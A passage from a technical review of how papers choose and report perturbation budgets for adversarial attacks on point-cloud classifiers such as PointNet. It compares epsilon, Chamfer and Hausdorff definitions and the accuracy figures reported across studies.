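The estimate assumes that every moving point travelled exactly 0.05, that no later operation clipped or rescaled the result, and that every cloud had the same number of moving points. The last assumption is certainly false, but variation between clouds makes the true average only a little higher than the estimate. If half of the clouds had a length of 1.0 and the other half 1.4, the average length would still be 1.2, but the average number of moving points would be 592 instead of 576.

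The figure applies only to PointNet on ModelNet-Unique, the one combination with reported lengths, but it suggests a more realistic length for the sign step on that network. If the same 576 points took a sign step of 0.05, the length would be at most 2.08 rather than 2.77.

Qi and colleagues proved that a cloud can be reduced to a set of critical points no larger than the number of pooled channels, which is 1,024 in the standard network. Leaving ties aside, at least half of the points in a 2,048-point cloud therefore have no gradient in the basic PointNet, and a per-point step of 0.05 still produces a perturbation of length at most 1.6 across the whole cloud. The alignment subnetworks of the full network raise the limit on how many points can have a gradient.

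### Epsilon and the spacing of the points

Epsilon can be compared with the width of the object or with the distance between neighbouring points. The second comparison is probably a better guide to whether the surface still looks smooth. The spacings used for it are calculated from geometry and do not come from any paper.

Suppose $N$ points fall independently and uniformly on a surface of area $A$, as they roughly do when a program samples a CAD model by face area. Around any one point, a disc of radius $r$ has area $\pi r^2$, and the chance that it contains no other point is about $e^{-\pi r^2 N/A}$. Adding up that chance over all radii gives the mean distance to the nearest neighbour:

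$$\bar d = \int_0^\infty e^{-\pi r^2 N/A}\,dr = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{A}{N}}.$$

A unit sphere has an area of $4\pi$, about 12.57, so 1,024 points on it have a mean spacing of 0.055. The largest flat square that fits in the sphere has a diagonal of 2 and an area of 2, which gives a mean spacing of 0.022. A real board has two faces and therefore twice the area, but if it is much thinner than the spacing, points on the opposite face also count as near neighbors, and the mean is still about 0.022.

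A convex object inside the unit sphere can't have more surface area than the sphere, so 0.055 is roughly the largest point spacing for convex shapes. A bookshelf or a car with a modelled interior can have more surface area, which puts the points further apart.

A full sign step of 0.05 moves a point 0.087, which is 1.6 times the mean spacing on the sphere and 3.9 times that on the flat square. A per-point step of 0.05 is slightly shorter than the mean spacing on the sphere and 2.3 times that on the square. So an epsilon that is small relative to the object's width can still move a point farther than the distance to its nearest neighbour.

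The comparison depends on how the program drew the points. Random sampling leaves some points almost touching and others isolated. Spreading the points as evenly as possible would give a spacing of up to about 0.12 on the sphere and 0.047 on the square. A full sign step of 0.05 would still exceed the spacing on the square but not on the sphere.

DGCNN starts by linking each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, so the relevant distance is the radius that encloses 20 points. With random sampling, this radius is about 0.28 on the sphere and 0.11 on the square. A sign step of 0.05 moves a point by 0.087, which is about a third of the radius on the sphere and more than three quarters of it on the square. The step can therefore change many entries in the neighbour lists of flat objects. PointNet has no neighbour lists, so spacing affects it only through the positions of individual points.

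A step longer than the spacing is not necessarily harmful. The random jitter that Qi and colleagues added in training, with a standard deviation of 0.02 per coordinate, moves a point by 0.035 (root mean square), which exceeds the spacing on the flat square. Over 1,024 points the jitter has a length of about 1.1, slightly more than the whole-cloud step of 1 that Liu and colleagues used as an attack. The attack differs in that its direction comes from the gradient.

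### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

All the limits so far compare each point with its original position. Chamfer and Hausdorff distance instead compare the clean and attacked clouds as sets, using the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. They also work when an attacker adds or removes points, which leaves no one-to-one match between the clouds.

Papers use the two names for different formulas. Write $X$ for the clean cloud and $X'$ for the attacked cloud. Zhang and colleagues measure in one direction, without squaring:

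$$D_C = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x'\in X'}\min_{x\in X}\|x-x'\|_2, \qquad D_H = \max_{x'\in X'}\min_{x\in X}\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

Their Chamfer distance $D_C$ is an average over the attacked points, and their Hausdorff distance $D_H$ is the worst case. Their statement that the distance is zero when the attacker only removes points implies this direction, because it is true only of an average over the attacked points. However, they write the budget with the two clouds in an order that, under their own definition, would average over the clean points.

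Naderi and Bajić, in their survey, square the distances, and their Chamfer distance adds up both directions:

$$D_C = \sum_{x'\in X'}\min_{x\in X}\|x-x'\|_2^2 + \sum_{x\in X}\min_{x'\in X'}\|x-x'\|_2^2, \qquad D_H = \max_{x\in X}\min_{x'\in X'}\|x-x'\|_2^2 .$$

They add that averaging the Chamfer distance over the number of points is optional. Their formula for the Hausdorff distance starts from the clean points, but their explanation of it starts from the attacked points, which can give a different answer. The explanation fits the formula of Xiang and colleagues, which squares the distances and goes only from the attacked cloud to the clean one. Xiang and colleagues also use a third version of the Chamfer distance, which averages squared distances in one direction.

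Four points are enough to show how much the numbers can differ. The points lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and we change the cloud in one of three ways: we lift the last point 0.1 off the line, lift both end points by 0.05, or slide the second point 0.1 along the line onto the third.

| Change | Length over the whole cloud | Chamfer, Zhang and colleagues | Chamfer, survey (summed) | Chamfer, survey (averaged) | Hausdorff, Zhang and colleagues | Hausdorff, survey formula |
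|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point lifted by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Two points lifted by 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| One point slid by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.01 |

No constant factor converts one Chamfer column into another. The first two changes are equal under the formula of Zhang and colleagues, but one is twice the other under the survey's. The last two changes are equal under the survey's formula, but the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives 0.025 for one and zero for the other. The summed version also grows with the number of points. With 256 copies of the four points, placed too far apart to affect one another, making the first change in each copy gives a sum of 5.12 and leaves both averaged versions unchanged.

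The slide gives zero in two columns because the moved point lands exactly on a clean one. On a real surface it would usually land between clean points, but never far from one. A random place on the surface is, on average, about as far from the nearest clean point as a clean point is from its nearest clean neighbour. For 1,024 points, that distance is 0.055 on the unit sphere and 0.022 on the flat square. A point that slides halfway round the sphere therefore adds about as much to the Chamfer distance as one that slides 0.2. A point lifted straight outward from the sphere adds the full height of the lift.

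Suppose an attacker discards all 1,024 points of the sphere and samples 1,024 new ones from the same surface. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the Chamfer distance for this harmless resampling would be about 0.055, which is within the largest budget they tested for their Pointwise Gradient method, 0.06. Under the survey's definition, it would be about 0.008 if averaged and 8 if summed.

Sliding points along the surface can still cause misclassification when the gradient determines the direction. An iterative attack by Liu and colleagues that keeps every point on its own triangle still made PointNet misclassify 26.0% of the ModelNet40 clouds it attacked. A Chamfer budget barely restricts this kind of attack.

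A single outlier also has little effect on the averaged Chamfer distance. If one point out of 1,024 moves by a full unit, the unsquared version rises by at most 0.001, while the Hausdorff distance can rise to 1. Zhang and colleagues prefer Chamfer distance for this reason, since real sensors produce outliers. But an attacker can exploit the same tolerance. When Xiang and colleagues added new points to clouds, the farthest one was 0.42 from the object under a Chamfer penalty and 0.18 under a Hausdorff penalty.

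An epsilon gives only an upper limit on these distances. A moved point is never further from the clean cloud than from its own old position, so the Chamfer distance of Zhang and colleagues cannot exceed the average movement per point. This limit is 0.028 for the per-point step of 0.05 that moved about 576 points. Their Hausdorff distance cannot exceed the largest movement, which is 0.087 for a sign step of 0.05.

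*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) describes a limit on each coordinate as a box around every point and states that this limit "corresponds to" the Hausdorff distance. Keeping every point in its box limits the Hausdorff distance, but points can leave their boxes even when that distance is small. For example, if two points at opposite ends of an object swap places, each moves by up to 2 units. Because the set of points is the same, the Hausdorff distance is zero and PointNet's output doesn't change.

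## How researchers have chosen the budget

After choosing a distance measure and a scaling for the coordinates, a researcher must still choose a value for epsilon. Few papers justify the value they use. Values from different papers also cannot always be compared directly, because epsilon limits the change to each coordinate in some papers and to the whole cloud in others.

The newest budget in the table below comes from *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small network to move attacked points back before a classifier receives the cloud. Several rows concern projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps and returns the cloud to the allowed region after each one.

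| Source | Attack | Budget | What the budget limits | Reason given for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whole-cloud normalised step, single or repeated | 1 | Euclidean length over the whole cloud | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Per-point normalised step, single or repeated | 0.05 | Distance moved by each point | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Repeated whole-cloud step towards a chosen wrong class | 5 | Euclidean length over the whole cloud | Targeted attacks are harder |
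| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Pointwise Gradient method | 0.01 to 0.06 | Chamfer distance | Several values tested |
| Zhang, Liang and colleagues | One gradient step, reported as FGSM | 0.1 and 0.2 | Unclear, because the formula has no sign function | None |
| Sun and colleagues | PGD with sign steps | 0.05 in training, 0.01 to 0.075 in tests | Change in each coordinate | Clouds still recognisable at 0.05 |
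| Sun and colleagues | PGD with a Euclidean limit | 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 | Root mean square change per coordinate | Taken from an earlier paper |
| *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* | All attacks that shift points | 0.16, and 0.20 in adversarial training | Change in each coordinate | One limit for all attacks, for fairness |
| *APC*, supplement | IFGM and PGD | 0.5 | Not stated | None |

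Papers often omit the scaling too. Sun and colleagues give a coordinate range of −1 to 1, and Liu and colleagues centred and scaled their clouds to match PointNet's settings. Zhang, Liang and colleagues give no range for their ShapeNet clouds, and neither the 2023 benchmark nor *APC* gives one for ModelNet40.

### What a budget of 0.5 could mean

The supplement to *APC* sets a budget of 0.5 and 100 steps for IFGM and PGD. Neither the supplement nor the main text specifies which distance this budget limits, although the supplement does so for several other attacks (Euclidean length for one, Chamfer distance for another). If 0.5 limits the change to each coordinate, the perturbation of a 1,024-point cloud can have a Euclidean length of up to 27.7. If it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the maximum is 55 times smaller.

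The accuracies that Jung and colleagues report fit the whole-cloud reading better. When Sun and colleagues ran PGD on an undefended PointNet with a limit of 0.05 per coordinate, accuracy fell to 1.3%. A per-coordinate limit ten times as large should leave practically nothing, but Jung and colleagues report 11.7%. They also report that discarding outlying points restores accuracy to 84.4%, not far below the 87.6% on clean clouds. A filter could plausibly do that if the attack had displaced a modest number of points, but it is hard to see how it could if every point had been free to move 0.87 in an object 2 units wide.

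This inference is not very secure. The whole-cloud reading fits the PointNet++ results poorly. Liu and colleagues fooled that network on 96.4% of clouds with a repeated whole-cloud attack at an epsilon of 1, whereas Jung and colleagues found that it still classified 48.2% correctly under PGD. The supplement also gives no step size. If the steps were small enough, 100 of them would never reach the limit, and the accuracies would not indicate what the limit was. The distance therefore remains unconfirmed, and this 0.5 cannot safely be compared with another paper's epsilon.

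### Judging by eye

Sun and colleagues explain their choice of budget most openly. They chose 0.05 "empirically" because, they wrote, no quantitative study had measured how much perturbation of a point cloud people can tolerate. To support the choice, they show pictures of attacked clouds and observe that the objects are still recognisable at that budget.

"Recognisable" is a weaker requirement than "imperceptible", the more common term in papers on adversarial attacks. A chair with a rough, fuzzy surface is still obviously a chair, though nobody would mistake it for the clean version. Recognisability is enough for measuring a classifier's errors, because the original label only has to remain correct. An attacker who wants to avoid notice needs more than that, so a budget justified only by recognisability doesn't support a claim that the perturbation is imperceptible.

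Pictures are also an uncertain test of either. A flat image of a cloud hides any movement of points towards or away from the viewer, and the size of the dots affects how rough a surface looks. In these papers, the people judging the pictures usually made the attack themselves and already know what the object is.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), whose GeoA3 attack tries to preserve the local curvature of the surface, collected human preferences through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Their abstract presents this as a qualitative evaluation alongside measurements of success rate and geometric regularity. Preferences can be used to rank one attack's clouds above another's, but they don't by themselves give the epsilon at which people begin to misname the object, which is the number Sun and colleagues lacked.

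To find the largest epsilon at which people still recognise the objects, an experimenter could show them clouds attacked at several values of epsilon and ask them to name each object, without showing them the clean version first. The experiment would also need clean clouds as a baseline, since Sun and colleagues found that people could not recognise some unaltered clouds in ScanObjectNN, a data set of real scans. The threshold would probably differ between classes. Moving the points by a given distance should make it harder to tell a chair from a stool than an airplane from a cup, so a single threshold for all 40 classes of ModelNet40 might be too loose for some and too strict for others.

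### Taking over earlier numbers

Using an earlier paper's budget makes results comparable, provided that the distance measure is also the same. Sun and colleagues kept both when they attacked GvG-PointNet++, a version of PointNet++ designed to detect and mask perturbed parts of a cloud. They took the values 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 from the paper that introduced the defence, along with the formula that converts them into a limit on Euclidean length. Their results therefore show what a better attack achieves within the limits the defenders had accepted, but not whether those limits were sensible.

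The budget of 0.5 in *APC* has less support in earlier work. Jung and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues for the PGD attack, but that citation does not explain the choice of 0.5. Liu and colleagues ran their gradient attacks with budgets of 1, 0.05 and 5, and used 0.5 only in their saliency-map attack.

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* tried to end this confusion by applying one limit of 0.16 per coordinate to every attack that shifts points. It criticizes most studies for using substantially different settings, including perturbation budgets, but gives no reason for choosing 0.16. Sun and colleagues used the same number as their middle value against GvG-PointNet++, but theirs was a root mean square over all coordinates, which lets some coordinates move much further. The benchmark doesn't indicate that its limit came from their work, and the match may be a coincidence.

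A common limit is also not entirely fair, because attacks differ in how much of it they use. PGD with sign steps raises the loss as far as it can within the box around each point, so it will tend to use most of the 0.16. Perturb, the attack by Xiang and colleagues, minimises the displacement and barely moves most of the points, so a limit of 0.16 would hardly constrain it. In the benchmark, PGD has the highest average success rate of the eleven attacks, 51.8%, and Perturb the lowest, 12.5%. Some of that gap may reflect how much of the limit each attack uses. The benchmark measures Chamfer and Hausdorff distances separately, and a reader needs those alongside the success rates to tell whether an attack does better because it is more efficient or because it makes larger changes to the point cloud.

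It is also unclear which attack the benchmark ran as PGD. The benchmark describes it as projecting each perturbed point onto the triangle from which it was sampled. That is the surface projection of Liu and colleagues, which was by far the weakest of their repeated gradient attacks. In the benchmark, PGD was the strongest of eleven attacks, which would be odd for the same method, even though the benchmark tested something different, whether clouds made on one network fool others. It seems more likely that the benchmark used a PGD that only keeps each coordinate within 0.16 of its starting value, despite this description.

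### Choosing the range where accuracy falls

Researchers can also choose epsilon by trying several values and keeping those at which accuracy is well below its clean level but well above zero. The test can't rank networks if they all score 0% or all score 85%.

The useful range of epsilon depends on the attack. Sun and colleagues tested PGD with 200 steps at 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075, and even the smallest value cut the accuracy of an undefended PointNet from 88.3% to 7.1%. Zhang, Liang and colleagues used a different data set and a single-step attack whose exact form is uncertain, and saw most of the loss of accuracy between 0.1 and 0.2. Someone using this method would choose an epsilon below 0.01 in the first case and above 0.1 in the second, for the same network architecture.

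The right budget also depends on the network. At 0.05, the undefended PointNet had very low accuracy under PGD, so that budget would be poor for comparing undefended networks. Sun and colleagues mainly used it on adversarially trained networks. It worked well for comparing PointNets with different pooling operations, whose accuracy ranged from 7.5% to 33.6%.

Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 1 for their untargeted attack to 5 for their targeted attack, because steering a cloud to one particular wrong class is harder than causing any error. Spread evenly, 5 units of length is 0.16 per point, five times as much as in the untargeted attack. The targeted attack reached an average success rate of 79.6%. The larger budget made the experiment informative, but because the two budgets differ, this rate doesn't show how much harder a targeted attack is than an untargeted one.

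A researcher who chooses a budget by its effect on accuracy can justify it for a particular comparison, but can't call the change small without looking at the object. Reporting accuracy over a range of budgets avoids most of this difficulty, and readers with a different view of what is small can find the result at their own value. Sun and colleagues report such a range for some of their networks.

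### Limits taken from the object itself

The clipping described earlier takes its limit from the mean spacing of the object's points, and the projection takes its limit from the triangles of the object's CAD model. Liu and colleagues added each to their repeated whole-cloud attack, which ran for 10 steps with an epsilon of 1.

| Limit added to the repeated attack | PointNet, ModelNet40 | PointNet++, ModelNet40 | PointNet, ModelNet-Unique | PointNet++, ModelNet-Unique | Average length, PointNet on ModelNet-Unique |
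|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 92.2% | 0.6 |
| Clipped to the mean spacing | 77.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 70.6% | 0.4 |
| Projected onto the surface | 26.0% | 24.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 0.2 |

Clipping to the spacing lowers the attack's success rate on ModelNet40 by only 13.1 percentage points for PointNet and 5.2 for PointNet++. Outliers therefore help the attack, but it can work without them. On ModelNet-Unique, the same limit lowers the success rate by 29.0 points for PointNet and 21.6 for PointNet++.

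Unlike a fixed epsilon, the spacing limit adapts to the object. By the earlier estimates of spacing, a thin square board gets less than half the limit that a ball does. The limit also shrinks as the cloud gets denser. Four times as many points on the same surface would halve the spacing and therefore the limit, although the object would only look sharper.

The printed formula for this limit would rescale every displacement to the mean spacing, but the average length of 0.4 suggests that the program clipped only the displacements that exceeded it. If 576 points, the number estimated for the single per-point step, had each moved by exactly the mean spacing, the length would be about 0.53 on the board and 1.3 on the ball. A repeated attack can reach more points than a single step, which would increase the length further. The evidence isn't conclusive, because thin objects such as guitars and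 lamps can have even smaller spacings than the board, and rescaling would then give shorter lengths.

Projection onto the surface reduces the attack's success rate far more. Some of that drop could come from the smaller movement, as the average length falls from 0.6 to 0.2. However, Liu and colleagues also raised epsilon, and success on ModelNet40 levelled off at around 30% to 40% on both networks. If the small movement had been the main obstacle, a larger epsilon should have kept helping. Rearranging points on an unchanged surface seems able to fool these networks on only a minority of objects.

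The drop from about 25% on ModelNet40 to under 5% on ModelNet-Unique hints at which objects those are. The unrestricted attack on PointNet++ loses only about 4 points between the two sets of classes. The larger drop may occur because uneven sampling mostly makes the classifier confuse similar classes, most of which ModelNet-Unique leaves out. This is a guess, since Liu and colleagues don't break down the errors by class.

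Surface projection keeps each point within its own triangle, so the distance a point can move depends on how the surface is divided into triangles. A flat tabletop may consist of two large triangles, which let a point slide a long way, while a curved vase of the same size may consist of thousands of tiny triangles, where a point can barely move. Splitting the tabletop into smaller triangles would make it more resistant to this attack without changing its shape. Allowing points to slide across edges onto neighbouring triangles would remove this dependence, but something else would then have to limit the distance.

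### Outlier removal as an upper limit

Since a point can move by any amount, Liu and colleagues propose using outlier removal to exclude absurd changes. They call it a necessary upper bound and argue that future attacks should have to contend with it. Their filter computes each point's average distance to its 10 nearest neighbours, takes the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the cloud, and discards every point whose average exceeds the mean by more than one standard deviation. An attack that relies on a few isolated points would then fail, even if it had a high success rate without the filter.

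The idea needs no value for epsilon and works at any scale. Doubling the size of the object doubles all the distances, so the filter discards the same points.

The test has to be whether the attack still works after filtering, because the filter can remove points even from a clean cloud. If the average distances followed a normal distribution, about 16% of the points in a clean cloud would lie above the threshold. Liu and colleagues report that the filter made PointNet misclassify 2.6% of the clean clouds it had previously classified correctly. The result of the test therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the cloud.

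The filter is also less sensitive to a change that affects all points alike, because it computes its threshold from the attacked cloud. An attack that roughens the whole surface raises the mean distance, which raises the threshold. A sign step that moves hundreds of points by equal amounts could therefore pass the filter, even though a single point moved a long way would not. The proposal limits only how far a point may stand out from the rest, so a researcher would still need an epsilon to limit how far the other points may move.

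Researchers would also need to agree on the filter's settings, because a cloud that passes with one set of settings might fail with another. The 2023 benchmark and *APC* both use the 2 nearest neighbours and 1.1 standard deviations for a filter of the same type.

### Sensor noise as a yardstick

Epsilon could also be based on how far a real scanner misplaces points. A perturbation no larger than that error would at least be of a size that occurs in real scans. Sun and colleagues instead kept the budget of 0.05 when they moved from synthetic clouds to the real scans of ScanObjectNN. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cited sensors as a reason to prefer the Chamfer distance, but did not use them to decide how large that distance could be.

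A single budget based on scanner error is hard to apply to a whole data set because objects differ in size. Scaling to the unit sphere divides distances by the object's radius. For illustration, if a scanner's random error had a standard deviation of 10 millimetres on each coordinate, the scaled error would be 0.02 for a chair 1 metre across, 0.0044 for a car 4.5 metres long and 0.2 for a cup 10 centimetres tall. The budget for the cup would be 45 times the budget for the car. Scaling also removes the object's original size from the data, so a researcher working with ModelNet40 would have to assume a typical size for every class.

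Converting a standard deviation to a limit involves another choice. For the chair, an epsilon of 0.02 would give a full sign step the same root mean square movement as the noise. But among 3,072 independent Gaussian errors, the largest exceeds 3.7 standard deviations about half of the time, so epsilon would have to be 0.074 for the box to contain the whole noisy cloud in half of all scans. The popular value of 0.05 lies between the two, which gives some support for using it on chairs, but this calculation doesn't cover cups.

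A budget matched to scanner noise would make the attack comparable to that noise only in size, because scanner errors do not follow the gradient of a classifier's loss. A high success rate within the noise level would show that a scanner could produce clouds that the classifier mislabels, but not that it is likely to.

### What a budget statement needs

To repeat an attack, another researcher needs more than the value of epsilon. The omissions above suggest what to include:

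- the distance, written as a formula, with a clear indication of whether the limit applies to a coordinate, a point or the whole cloud;
- the centring and scaling of the clouds, whether the program rescales them after the attack, and the number of points;
- the update itself, in particular whether it uses the sign of the gradient, and how it normalises the gradient if not;
- for a repeated attack, the number of steps, the size of each step, the starting point, and how the program returns the cloud to the allowed region;
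- any further operation, such as clipping to the spacing or projection onto a mesh, and the order in which the program applies it.

Repeated attacks also have a step size, which is easy to overlook. The formula Liu and colleagues give for their repeated attack adds a full epsilon at every step, so ten steps of length 1 could in principle displace a cloud by 10. They report an average displacement of 0.6, which suggests that their program used smaller steps than the formula. Sun and colleagues describe their steps more clearly. Their 200-step attack starts from a random position in the allowed region and moves each coordinate by one tenth of epsilon per step.

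A paper can fully state the budget for a single sign step in one sentence, such as "We took one step of 0.05 along the sign of the loss gradient, on clouds of 1,024 points centred on their mean and scaled to put the farthest point at distance 1, and did not rescale the clouds afterwards." Reporting the average Euclidean length of the perturbation as well helps a reader check which update the program ran.

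## Accuracy lost to a single step by undefended networks

In published tests, an undefended PointNet's accuracy after one gradient step ranges from 17% to 87%. The tests differ in the step, the budget, the data and sometimes the scaling, so each figure is hard to interpret without its setup.

### Two steps compared on the same networks

In 2019 Liu and colleagues tested two single-step attacks on PointNet and PointNet++, one whole-cloud (epsilon 1) and one per-point (epsilon 0.05). They attacked only correctly classified clouds, so the table converts their success rates using clean accuracies of about 90% on ModelNet40 and 96% on the 16-class ModelNet-Unique.

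| Step and network | Success rate, ModelNet40 | Accuracy under attack, ModelNet40 | Success rate, ModelNet-Unique | Accuracy under attack, ModelNet-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-cloud, PointNet | 58.8% | about 37% | 39.8% | about 58% |
| Per-point, PointNet | 40.0% | about 54% | 14.1% | about 82% |
| Whole-cloud, PointNet++ | 36.5% | about 57% | 36.1% | about 61% |
| Per-point, PointNet++ | 31.0% | about 62% | 24.7% | about 72% |

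With roughly 2,200 attacked clouds on ModelNet40, the standard error of a success rate is about one percentage point, so the differences between the steps on that dataset are too large to be sampling noise. PointNet++ resisted better than PointNet in three of the four comparisons, all but the per-point step on ModelNet-Unique.

### Moving a few points a long way

On ModelNet-Unique, the per-point step fooled PointNet about a third as often as the whole-cloud step, even though it changed the clouds more, with an average length of 1.2 compared with 1.0.

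The linear approximation goes some way towards explaining this. Dividing the predicted rise in the loss for the per-point step by the one for the whole-cloud step gives

$$0.05\sqrt{k}, \qquad k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \|g_i\|_2\right)^2}{\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2}.$$

The number $k$ measures how widely the gradient is spread across the points. It equals the number of moving points if their gradients all have the same length, and it approaches 1 if a single point has nearly all of the gradient. The two steps should do equal harm at $k = 400$. If the estimated 576 or so moving points all had equally long gradients, the per-point step would have a 20% advantage. At $k = 100$, its predicted rise is half that of the whole-cloud step. Gradients in a real network are unlikely to be anywhere near equal in length, so the whole-cloud step should usually do more harm at these two budgets, even before any point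 has moved far enough to look like an outlier.

Outliers probably add to the effect. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) gives a mean nearest-neighbour distance of around 0.05 in normalised clouds, so a per-point step of 0.05 moves a point by about the distance to its nearest neighbour and leaves it close to the surface. The whole-cloud step can move a few points much further. When Liu and colleagues filtered out outliers before classification, the success rate of the whole-cloud step fell from 39.8% to 4.6%, while that of the per-point step fell only from 14.1% to 9.1%.

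Their saliency-map attack, which moves at most ten points over ten rounds, is a more extreme case. It fooled PointNet on 40.9% of the ModelNet-Unique clouds, about as often as the whole-cloud step, but fooled PointNet++ on only 2.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that PointNet++ can ignore large displacements because it groups nearby points. If so, distant outliers can't be the main reason the whole-cloud step also worked better than the per-point step on PointNet++. The uneven gradient is the likelier reason.

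Whether the whole-cloud step is the better attack depends on how the perturbation is limited. Shortening the per-point step to the whole-cloud step's length of 1.0 would presumably widen the gap, but limiting every point's movement to 0.05 would favour the per-point step.

### Classes that look alike

Liu and colleagues expected the attacks to be less effective on ModelNet-Unique, and PointNet's results fit this. The per-point step lowered its accuracy by about 36 percentage points on ModelNet40 and about 14 on ModelNet-Unique. A slightly rough surface may be enough to make the network confuse two similar classes, but not an airplane and a cup.

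The success rate for PointNet++ under the whole-cloud step, however, barely changed, from 36.5% to 36.1%, so confusion between similar classes can't account for much of its loss of accuracy unless something else offset the easier choice of classes.

The comparison also changes both the network and the test clouds, because the networks attacked on ModelNet-Unique were trained on its 16 classes. A cleaner test would keep the 40-class network, attack only clouds from those 16 classes, and count how many of the wrong labels were for classes similar to the correct one. A table of the labels given to the attacked clouds would provide most of this information, but the published results don't include one for the one-step attacks.

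### A larger epsilon that cost less

Accuracy fell much less in the 2020 Defense-PointNet experiment of Zhang, Liang and colleagues. They trained an ordinary PointNet on 12,137 ShapeNet clouds in 16 classes and tested it on another 2,874. Its accuracy on the clean test clouds was 96.62% (the text once has 96.96%, apparently by mistake). After one gradient step, accuracy was 86.57% at an epsilon of 0.1 and 64.78% at 0.2. If the clouds misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the attack succeeded on 10.4% and 33.0% of the clouds that the network had classified correctly.

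The smaller of these epsilons is twice the 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used for the per-point step, which succeeded against PointNet on 40.0% of ModelNet40 clouds. Several things could explain why the attack with twice the epsilon did less damage.

One is the data, and a later experiment helps here. In *PointCAT*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022) attacked four undefended networks on both ModelNet40 and a 16-class ShapeNet set that has the same numbers of training and test clouds as the one above. One of the networks was CurveNet, which gathers features along chains of points through the cloud. Their untargeted "FGM" attack had a Euclidean limit of 0.02 per coordinate (root mean square), or about 1.1 over the whole cloud.

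| Network | ModelNet40, clean | ModelNet40, after one step | ShapeNet, clean | ShapeNet, after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.3% | 16.8% | 98.7% | 46.4% |
| PointNet++ | 91.9% | 43.6% | 99.0% | 82.5% |
| DGCNN | 92.3% | 56.7% | 99.1% | 85.8% |
| CurveNet | 93.8% | 57.1% | 98.9% | 65.8% |

The accuracies after the step are 100% minus the success rates that Huang and colleagues report. These rates seem to cover every test cloud, counting those misclassified before the attack as successes. The one-step rates on ModelNet40 all correspond to whole numbers of clouds out of 2,468 (2,053 for PointNet). Some of the repeated attacks also reach 100%, which would be impossible if only newly misclassified clouds counted as successes out of that total. The same conversion would be wrong for the rates that Liu and colleagues report.

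The length of the step is uncertain. The setup specifies 10 iterations for untargeted gradient attacks and divides the budget by the number of iterations. FGM is by name a one-step method, so it presumably used the whole 1.1 at once, but if the program divided the budget for FGM too, it would have moved the clouds only 0.11.

The step, whatever its length, was equally long on both data sets, and every network lost less accuracy on ShapeNet. PointNet lost 72 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 52 on ShapeNet. The choice of data therefore explains part of the small loss in the Defense-PointNet experiment, but probably not all of it. Even on ShapeNet, PointNet lost more than half of its accuracy to a step of length 1.1 or less, whereas a sign step of 0.1 on 1,024 points can be up to 5.5 long and supposedly lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points.

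The class balance may also help, because a network that labelled every attacked cloud a table would still score about 31% if the test set has the same proportions as the whole ShapeNet subset. Accuracy for each class would show whether this matters, but Zhang, Liang and colleagues report only overall figures. The number of classes may help too. On the 16 classes of ModelNet-Unique, Liu and colleagues' per-point step succeeded against PointNet 14.1% of the time, not far from 10.4%.

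That leaves the missing sign function in the printed formula. With clean probabilities of 0.99 or more, a raw gradient step would be tiny, and a rough calculation shows how tiny. Suppose only one wrong class competes with the true one, and the gap between their scores closes at a steady rate as the cloud moves along the gradient. If a displacement of length $d$ would just flip the label, then a raw step on the cross-entropy loss flips it only when

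$$d^2 \le \epsilon\,(1-p_y)\,\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}.$$

For $p_y = 0.99$ and an epsilon of 0.2, $d$ can be at most about 0.1. The optimised attack by Xiang and colleagues needed an average length of 0.30 on PointNet, although it aimed at a chosen wrong class, which is harder. Averaging the loss over a batch of 32 clouds would reduce the limit on $d$ to 0.017. A third of the clouds are unlikely to have been that close to being misclassified.

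But the result for the sign step is hard to believe too. At an epsilon of 0.2, the step can move a point by 0.35, more than a sixth of the unit sphere's diameter, yet the network supposedly still classified 65% of the clouds correctly. We don't know how the clouds were scaled, though, and this accuracy would be less surprising if their coordinates extended beyond the unit sphere.

Neither reading fits well. This explanation is the easiest to check, because anyone can train a PointNet on the same split, run both updates at 0.1 and 0.2, and see which comes closer to 86.57% and 64.78%. Until someone does, these two numbers shouldn't be cited as the effect of a sign step on accuracy.

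### The same step in different hands

Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also report different results for PointNet on ModelNet40, where both groups used a Euclidean limit on the whole cloud. One step left about 17% accuracy in Huang's test, with a budget of 1.1, and 37% in Liu's, with a budget of 1.0.

Scaling may explain the difference between the two groups' results. Huang and colleagues rescaled their clouds into a "unit cube". If its sides have length 1, the objects are 1.15 to 2 times smaller than in the unit sphere, depending on their shape, so the same displacement is larger relative to the object by the same factor. If the cube runs from −1 to 1, the objects are at least as large as in the sphere, and scaling can't explain the difference. Each group also trained its own networks, which could matter.

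A single step can easily push a cloud out of its class, but their targeted results show that it gives little control over which wrong label the cloud receives. With four times the budget, a targeted step produced the chosen label on only 2.8% to 4.8% of ModelNet40 clouds, depending on the network. A wrong label picked at random from the other 39 classes would match the target 2.6% of the time. *LG-GAN* (2020) reports a success rate of 0.1% for targeted FGSM against PointNet++. A rate so far below chance suggests that most of those clouds kept their original label.

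### Literal sign steps

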